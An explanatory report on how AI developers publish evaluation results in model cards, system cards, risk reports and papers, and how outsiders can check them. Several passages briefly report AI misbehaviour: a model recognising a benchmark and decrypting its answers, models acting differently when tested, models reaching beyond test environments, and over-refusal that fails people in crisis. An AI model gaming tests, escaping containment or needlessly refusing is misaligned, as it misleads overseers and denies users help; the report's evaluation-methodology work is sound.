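# Model cards, safety reports and research papers as ways of publishing AI evaluation results

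## What are model cards, system cards, safety reports and research papers?

Model cards, system cards and safety reports are documents in which an AI developer describes a model, the tests it ran on the model and its conclusions. The developer decides what to include and usually publishes the document on the day it releases the model. This report uses *launch document* for any document that a developer publishes about a model at or near its release. Research papers are an older format in which researchers describe a method and a result. They post the paper publicly and often submit it to a journal or conference that asks independent experts to review it. AI companies publish most of their safety test results in launch documents and only some in papers.

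### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a one- to two-page record, called a model card. Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference the following January. They compared model cards to the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components, which list how a part performs under different test conditions. Machine learning had no similar practice, although it was already used in health care, hiring and law enforcement.

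The card has nine parts. *Model details* give the developer, version, date and type of model. *Intended use* covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against. *Factors* are what might change performance, such as who is in a photograph or which camera took it, and *metrics* are the measures of performance, with the reasons for choosing them. The other parts are *evaluation data* (the examples on which the developer tests the model), *training data* (the examples from which the model learns), *quantitative analyses* (the results), *ethical considerations*, and *caveats and recommendations*. Mitchell and colleagues accepted from the start that a developer might be unable to describe its training data fully, for instance because they were proprietary.

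"Model Cards for Model Reporting" called for separate results for each group of people (by age, gender or skin type), for each condition (lighting, humidity, camera) and for combinations of these, because an average can hide failures that affect only a few people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Models came with little documentation at the time, so users had little chance of foreseeing these errors.

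The proposal's worked example is a smile detector. When it labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed many real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector may suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence. In a second example, the first version of a filter for toxic comments performed badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth version performed far more evenly. The proposal therefore recommends updating the card with every new release.

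The intended readers included engineers, policymakers, companies choosing a model, and people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. It is doubtful that this last group got much from it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that this kind of documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The format still spread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 cards and finds that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

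Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy rely on the integrity of whoever creates it. They thought it unlikely that any standard would soon prevent misleading results, and recommended third-party audits alongside the card. The same reservations apply to every document that has since developed from the model card.

### System cards

A model card describes one model and leaves out the rest of the product that uses it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave this as its reason for introducing system cards in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). It pointed out that an image classifier can do one job in a system that flags harmful content and a different job in a system that recommends posts. Meta's prototype card covered Instagram's feed ranking, which orders the unseen posts from accounts a person follows. Meta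 hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand the card, but conceded that such a card goes out of date quickly because the system keeps changing, and that too much detail could help attackers.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the same name for a different kind of document. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* tentatively identifies the card for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as the first to accompany a model release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023, with a footnote that credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. The card catalogues hazards, whereas Meta had explained a product to its users. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts to help it understand the risks, and it compared an early version of the model, which had minimal safety measures, with the version it launched. The card also covers measures outside the model, such as usage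 rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

Current cards follow this plan on a much larger scale. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, another leading developer, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. It runs past 300 pages, with chapters on weapons risks, cyberattacks, the model's conduct, its possible welfare and its general abilities.

### Frontier safety reports and risk reports

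A *frontier safety report* compares a model's test results with the developer's own thresholds for severe risk ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). It can stand alone or form part of a system card, as in Anthropic's June 2026 card, where it takes up about 40 pages. That chapter follows from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, which the company adopted in September 2023. Anthropic has since written that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Two of the thresholds in the card concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new kinds.

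A *risk report* presents this assessment separately from the launch of any one model. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Anthropic promises to describe how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

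Anthropic's own experts draft the text, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. Outside review is required when the company's Long Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Outside review is still new. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of the August 2026 report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it redacted nothing.

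### Preprints and peer-reviewed papers

In *peer review*, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to independent experts, and the authors must answer their objections before publication. A *preprint* is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it. The host website may screen for topic and form, but no expert has to accept the findings. The model card proposal appeared as a preprint in October 2018 and as a peer-reviewed conference paper three months later.

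Company staff also write papers, and a preprint can serve as a launch document. OpenAI (2023) presented GPT-4 in a technical report that looks like a scientific paper, with the system card included after the appendix. At release, the report was 98 pages long (Willison, 2023). Developers' main reports on leading models are rarely peer-reviewed. The best-known exception is DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in 2025.

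| Document | Author | Date relative to release | Intended reader | Usual length | Review of the text before publication | Method of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | With the release | Engineers, buyers, policymakers, people affected | 1–2 pages in the 2019 proposal | Developer's own staff | Updated card for each model version |
| System card | Developer | Usually the same day | Specialists, customers, interested public | Tens to hundreds of pages | Developer's own staff; outsiders may contribute tests | Dated changes to the online text |
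| Frontier safety report | Developer | At or near release | Safety specialists, policymakers | Tens of pages, often inside a system card | Developer's own staff | Revised text, or the next report |
| Risk report | Developer | Every 3–6 months at Anthropic, whatever the release dates | Public, outside reviewers, company staff | More than 80 pages (August 2026) | Internal experts and executives; sometimes outsiders | The next risk report |
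| Preprint | Any researcher, company staff included | Any time | Other researchers | No fixed limit | No expert review required | New version beside the old |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Any researcher, company staff included | Often months later | Other researchers | About 10 pages at a conference, often with appendices | Independent experts whom the journal or conference chooses | Published correction or retraction |

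Developers can correct system cards quickly. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card, Anthropic listed its changes at the front. These included fixing graphs labelled Mythos instead of Fable and updating the description of a safeguard whose behaviour it had changed. Risk reports take longer to correct. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off and downgraded one of its own verdicts from February.

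Actual usage is less consistent than the table suggests, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Meta's *System cards* page still uses the term for an explanation of how a product works, while OpenAI and Anthropic use it for a record of tests and safety measures. Anthropic has used "risk report" in two senses, for its periodic reports and, before those began, for a "Sabotage Risk Report" on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI included the GPT-4 system card in a "technical report".

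### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is a test of a model under set conditions. To evaluate the smile detector, for instance, a tester shows it photographs with known answers and counts the errors. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, and a *third-party evaluation* is one run by an organisation other than the developer. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran an evaluation of both kinds when it examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

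*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A model that fails a hacking exercise on its first try may pass on its twentieth, so a tester who stopped after one try would underestimate it.

The *harness* is the software that runs the model during a test. In a programming test, it supplies the faulty code, lets the model try a repair, returns the error messages and records the final answer. The same model will probably score lower if the harness stops it after five minutes than if it gets an hour.

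*Safeguards* are the refusal training, classifiers and access limits meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They can greatly change test results, as Anthropic's June 2026 release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. The two models share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that detect risky requests and, in the company's apps, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On cyber tests, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8.

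*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the training data includes a website with a mathematics test and its solutions, the model may recall the solutions, which makes a high score weak evidence of mathematical skill.

### Scores and safety claims

A score is the number of tasks a model got right in a particular test, with a particular harness and with certain safeguards on or off. A *safety claim* is a statement that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. The Alignment Research Center's observations in its trials of GPT-4 were test results, while OpenAI's conclusion that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own was a safety claim. Similarly, Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5 produced scores, which the company used with other evidence to judge that the model had not crossed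 the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

To argue from the score to the claim, the developer has to assume that its elicitation was good enough, that the test resembles the real task, and that the threshold is set at the right level. If the claim depends on safeguards, those safeguards must also withstand attempts to bypass them. An outsider could therefore reproduce the score and still reject the claim.

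Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out such an argument step by step. Its case on misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, one of which is based on the company's assessment of the models in question. The other three are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way these models learned.

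A claim can also change without any change in the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

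## What does an outsider need in order to check a reported result?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model answered 23 of 33 questions correctly in a test of laboratory biology, and concludes that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. An outsider can check this at four levels: interpret the score, recompute it from the developer's data, rerun the test, or test the same claim by another method. Each level requires different information or access, which the developer may not have provided even if the launch document is long. A 300-page model card, for example, may omit even the number of questions in a test.

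### Four levels of checking

To interpret the score, a reader has to work out what 23 correct answers show about the model. This takes no data or access to the model, only a good description of the test that covers what the questions were like, how the model had to answer them, how people or other models performed, and which score would have worried the developer. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that supports. She points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. A multiple-choice score may therefore overstate what a model can recall unprompted. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed. *Measurement to Meaning*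 (2025) makes the same distinction for mathematics, where a high score might indicate skill at test problems or a broader ability to reason.

To recompute a score, an outsider needs the model's answer to every question, the grade for each answer, and the rules for combining grades and excluding questions. Suppose a test had 36 questions and the developer dropped three because graders disagreed about them. If the model got all three wrong, dropping them raises its score from 64% to 70%. This may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only "70%" cannot judge. An outsider who also has the answer key can regrade the answers. These checks do not require access to the model, so they remain possible after the developer withdraws it. They will not reveal a fault in the test itself, such as a broken tool that made the model fail.

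To rerun an evaluation, an outsider needs the questions, the grading method, the harness with its settings, and the same version of the model with the same safeguards on or off. Even small omissions can matter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports on programming tests in which a model works through a task with software tools. It found that the computing setup alone could shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models on public rankings. Two careful testers could therefore get different results from the same model and questions. Matching results can also be wrong, because a rerun with the same faulty answer key will reproduce the faulty score.

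Testing the claim by another method avoids this problem. For the biology claim, an outsider might ask novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, half with the model's help and half without, and compare the groups. Researchers call this a *human uplift study*. The outsider needs access to the model, a precise statement of the claim, and a good deal of money and expertise, but not the developer's questions or data.

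OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of what a second method can reveal. To measure whether its models behave as intended, OpenAI uses fixed tests, observations of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. It compared tests with real use for models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test therefore indicated which models behaved better, but rerunning it would not have revealed that it was a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave.

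### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes what a developer should publish so that outsiders can properly interpret its scores on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include staff of METR, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and of the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but does not fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

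| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question; the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; origin of the answer key; for human graders, their qualifications, procedure and agreement; for an automated grader, the model used, its instructions and any comparison with other graders |
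| Elicitation | 3 | Model versions; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools, attempts and resource limits |
| Performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores, such as the average and the maximum; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | For a human comparison, the participants, their scores and their working conditions; otherwise, the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
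| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; expected near-term progress; time available to consider the results; disagreements |

A developer gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Some criteria are alternatives, so no typical test has to meet all 28. For example, the criteria for graders and for a missing human baseline don't apply to a multiple-choice test that has a baseline, which leaves 20. All the information must appear in a single document, so a developer that uses a published test gets no credit for a human baseline reported only in the original paper.

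Readers cannot connect a test score to a danger if the developer leaves out the test's *threat relevance*. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) identifies this gap in Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to retrieve facts or make plans, or whether a high-level summary would count as a correct answer.

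Readers also need to know what a given score would mean. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory problems, on which science or engineering undergraduates score 60%. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score doesn't establish that a model has it. If the 33-question test at the start of this section had the same threshold, a score of 70% would not support the developer's reassuring conclusion.

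If a report leaves out details of *test construction and grading*, readers can miss a change in the model. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct option. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI named the format it used and could not have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published, but readers had no warning that the format might hide an improvement. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI clearly explained its change of format for another test in the same report.

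Open-ended answers avoid the multiple-choice problem but need a grader. Human experts may disagree, and an automated grader may favour answers from its own model family. A rubric can also be too strict, rejecting a correct answer in unusual units, or too lenient, giving credit for a guess. This is why grading has nine criteria, more than any other group.

A low score is ambiguous unless the report describes *elicitation*, the work testers did to draw out the model's skills. The model may lack the skill, it may have refused to answer, or the testers may have done too little elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, improved scores enough to rival those of much larger models. An attacker who puts in more effort than the testers could therefore get more out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing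 a model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards will usually give a better idea of what an attacker could achieve, but it does not always score higher. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of an earlier model, the version with safeguards did better, perhaps because training the other version not to refuse had also made it less capable.

For *performance*, the choice of statistic matters because an average can hide a rare but dangerous answer, and a maximum can make an unreliable model look dependable. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which one model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% when the testers add supporting software, raise the model's resource limits and count the best of five answers. Both figures are correct, and a developer that had run both tests could publish whichever suited it. Under the standard, developers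 should therefore report results under alternative conditions or state that they did no such tests.

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked a human *baseline*. It compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether its level was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than the model had.

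Comparing each model only to other models can also let the accepted level of danger rise with every release. Human baselines can mislead too. Experts who are short of time or have no incentive to try hard will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers therefore have to report how much time participants had, what resources they could use and what incentives they had.

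If the developer omits its *interpretation*, readers see the scores and the verdict but not the reasoning that connects them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would have changed the verdict, and whether they registered this beforehand in public or with a credible third party. Otherwise a company could move its threshold after seeing the scores. They also ask how long staff had to consider the results, since in some past releases it was only hours or days. Their example of a good answer about disagreements describes three dissenters on a safety team of eight, each person's reasons and management's response. Few companies are likely to volunteer that much, though it would help an outsider find weak points in the reasoning.

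STREAM assesses only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers could see the flaws. The researchers consider anything less than full marks too little for independent scrutiny, and none of the three 2025 reports in the comparison got full marks. Even if a report did, outsiders could not recompute the model's test score, because STREAM does not require the model's answer to each question. The researchers also concede that private models, software or questions may prevent outsiders from rerunning a test, however detailed the report is. Unless an outside body has seen the evidence, readers also have to take the developer's word that its description is true.

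### Three calculations a reader can do

Readers can do some checks with a calculator if the developer has given the right numbers. The scores in these examples are invented.

The 23 correct answers out of 33 give a score of 70%. If the questions are a fair sample of those the testers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 33), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of uncertainty, extends about two standard errors, or 16 points, in each direction, from 54% to 85%. If the previous model got 21 questions right, or 64%, the new model's gain of 6 points would be far smaller than that margin, so it would be no evidence of improvement.

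Comparing the two models question by question would not help here, although it can be more precise when both answer the same questions. Even if the new model got everything right that the old one did, plus two more, the models would differ on only two questions. When two equally good models differ on two questions, both differences favour the same model half the time. The developer would need about 325 questions to bring the margin for a single score down to 5 points. Running the same 33 questions ten times would reduce the effect of chance variation in the model's answers, but it would not be equivalent to asking 330 different questions, so a reader needs to know both the number of questions and the number of runs.

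The second calculation concerns repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and fails in 80%, the chance that it fails five independent attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it succeeds at least once 67% of the time. A developer could report either 20% or 67% as the model's "success rate", so it must say which it is giving. The more relevant figure depends on the threat. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see at once which attempt worked, so the chance of at least one success matters most. Someone following biological instructions may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of five answers was right, so the single-attempt rate matters more.

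Readers cannot safely convert a success rate for one attempt per task into a rate for five attempts. Suppose a model scores 20% because it always solves one task in five and never solves the rest. Five attempts at each task would still give 20%. The conversion works only if every attempt at every task has the same independent chance of success, and readers need the results for each task to check this.

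The third calculation applies to safeguards. If a developer sends 300 dangerous requests to a model and the safeguards block them all, the test still cannot exclude a failure rate of about 1% by the usual 95% standard. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A million such requests would produce about 10,000 failures at that rate. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take around 30,000 trials without a failure.

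If the 300 requests are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, they are not independent. They may provide little more information than 30 trials, and the failure rate could then be as high as about 10%. The result also applies only to the kinds of request in the test, and attackers will look for other kinds.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Developers have begun to give similar advice. On 13 November, Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The company uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests that STREAM covers instead measure what a model can do. The requests in a safety evaluation include openly harmful ones, such as asking for methods of self-harm, and innocent but risky ones,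 such as asking for the right dose of a drug.

Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". This admission is useful because Anthropic makes such comparisons in its own launch documents.

Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reported that Anthropic advises developers to bring measurement specialists together with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good answer looks like. Anthropic also warns that results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. It wants developers to choose measures that capture the behaviour they wish to prevent, a property called *construct validity*. Refusal rates often lack this property. A model that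 refuses every question about suicide would score very well on refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs support or directions to human help.

Anthropic's remedy is to count both harmful answers and needless refusals. A developer that reported only one of these rates could improve it by making the model refuse more or less often, and readers would not notice that the other rate had worsened. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's separate guidance for a $5 million grant programme, also recommends counting both, and calls for a precise statement of what counts as a pass or a fail.

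Anthropic also criticizes tests that consist of a single message. People extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give an inappropriate answer by the fifth. For outsiders to check a safeguard test, its description should therefore give both the number of conversations and the number of messages in each.

According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. This advice on documentation overlaps considerably with STREAM. Developers who do not know where to begin should define what they want to measure before testing, validate their graders and report uncertainty. Defining the measure in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a test after the results are in. Rerunning a test requires a record of its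 configuration, which helps outsiders only if the company shares it.

Rerunning a test can be dangerous, because some tests switch off a model's usual safeguards and the model may then reach beyond the test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic strengthened these environments and temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. It added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection. An outsider who wanted to repeat such a test would need comparable containment as well as the questions and the model. Changes to test conditions can also make earlier and later scores hard to compare, so the record of a test should include its date and restrictions.

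### Hazardous questions and private tests

An outsider needs the test questions to rerun an evaluation, but developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold them. A detailed set of questions and answers about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. Descriptions of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could help others repeat the attacks. McCaslin and colleagues do not ask developers to publish such material.

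For hazardous questions, they recommend a redacted example. Their invented sample is a request for a way to modify a pathogen. They black out the pathogen's name, the property to be changed and the steps of the answer, but keep the list of what the answer must cover and the approximate length of the missing passages. They also report that the question is at the test's 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can see that the model had to produce a long technical procedure and that the example is typical, without learning the procedure.

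Where redaction would remove too much, STREAM relies on *third-party attestation*. The developer gives the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body in its report. A developer that does this loses no marks for the omission. The arrangement is sensible, but readers learn very little if the third party confirms only that it received the details. The statement is real evidence if the third party confirms that it examined the elicitation and found it adequate, especially if it also reports how long the examination took and what the examiners could not see.

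Contamination is another reason to keep test questions secret, even harmless ones. A model may learn a public test's answers in training or find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to the test had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of computer code, which could appear in a model's search results. Anthropic also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

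If a test's questions are public, anyone can rerun it, but a model may score highly because it memorized the answers or found them by searching. If the questions are private, the score is more trustworthy in principle, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Redaction cannot resolve this conflict. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, which gives readers a much better idea of the test and keeps most of the benefit of secrecy. To rerun the test, however, someone outside the company still has to hold the questions or get access to them.

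Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. The public would then be able to read the evaluators' conclusions without seeing all the information behind them.

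There is much less reason to keep most of what STREAM requires secret. Publishing the number of questions, the margin of error, the agreement between graders and the time staff had to consider the results would neither contaminate a test nor help anyone build a weapon.

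## How much do launch documents disclose?

The leading American developers publish launch documents for at least some of their major models, though not always on time. Large Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for specific models. Even the most detailed documents give scores and conclusions but often leave out the sample questions, elicitation methods and test settings that readers need to interpret them. Several research groups have measured these gaps, and their figures range from about 1% to 95%, largely because they count different things.

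### How many releases have a safety result?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had a result published at or before launch, and the other 22 results came after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

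Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the firm searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A result counted only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive finding. It could cover harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The firm ignored general assurances that a company had trained or tested a model safely. DeepSeek, for example, states in a general document that it evaluates safety and runs attack tests, which describes the company's policy but not how any particular version performed.

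The 3.6% figure is low partly because SemiAnalysis counts each size and version of a model as a separate release and does not extend a flagship's result to the smaller ones. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and reports tests of only the largest, its rate is one in eight, even though the largest probably matters most for severe risk. The count also goes back to 2021, the year before the first system card for a model release, so it includes years when hardly anyone reported such tests. Excluding the 116 research models in the sample would raise the share only slightly, to at most 4.2%.

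According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis itself warns that the companies' percentages are not a safety ranking, because companies name their model versions and sizes differently. It also warns that a company that published nothing may still have tested its models privately.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how the firm counts model sizes, and the gap is serious because American companies have set thresholds for these risks. But SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Indian Express notes only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some major launches. The American percentage might well be low too if the count included every small and experimental model.

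Safety documents are also often missing for products built on a model. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision), found that only four of 30 agents had safety documents of their own. The model inside an agent may have a system card, but the agent adds tools, such as a web browser, and permission to use them. Readers may therefore learn little about what the agent can do from results for the model alone.

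Outside the leading companies, model cards are common but contain little about safety. The cards in *What's documented in AI?* came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the same site more closely. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's inner workings.

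Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documentation they examined, and information about a model's use appeared under 97 of them. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed a card with nine standard parts so that readers could compare models, but with section names this varied, most readers would have to search two cards from beginning to end to compare them.

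### Late and missing documents

In 2025, two of the largest American developers released models without the documents readers expected. Google was considerably late with a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments to release them. Meta released its flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by researchers who score AI companies on what they disclose, describes both cases.

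The Gemini 2.5 Pro report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June 2025. OpenAI published its o3 report on 16 April and Anthropic published its Claude 4 report on 22 May, each on the day it released the model. All three companies had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, so different testing commitments do not explain the difference in timing.

Llama 4 is harder to classify because Meta published some documentation but no full account of how it built and tested the model. Mamirov and colleagues found that the documentation covered the model's environmental footprint, safeguards and critical risks, so a count of releases with a safety document would probably include Llama 4.

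A document published after a model's release can be as informative as one published on time, and outsiders can check its scores just as well. But by then people are already using the model, and criticism can no longer influence the decision to release it. This matters most for a model like Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download. If someone finds a flaw in the safety tests, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

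### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most comprehensive measure of disclosure scores companies rather than documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The indicators cover the data and computing power that go into a model, its properties and release, and its use and effects on society.

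The companies in the Index averaged 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the companies at the centre of the safety debate, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies in 2025, so the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much companies had cut back. The revised indicators include new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Wan and colleagues also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four were in the bottom half. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

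A change of method had also raised the 2024 average. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and in these the companies published previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the researchers collected the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, because some companies did not submit a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into reporting to the Index, and it can include credit for information that does not appear in any launch document.

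Even so, some of the decline looks real. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points. These are large drops for companies that the researchers had scored before, although the new indicators may explain part of them. The new indicators alone could easily explain the losses of two to six points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

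Companies typically tested their flagship models for a wide range of abilities and risks, and published many results. But they often disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce those results, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot rule out contamination for any score in a launch document.

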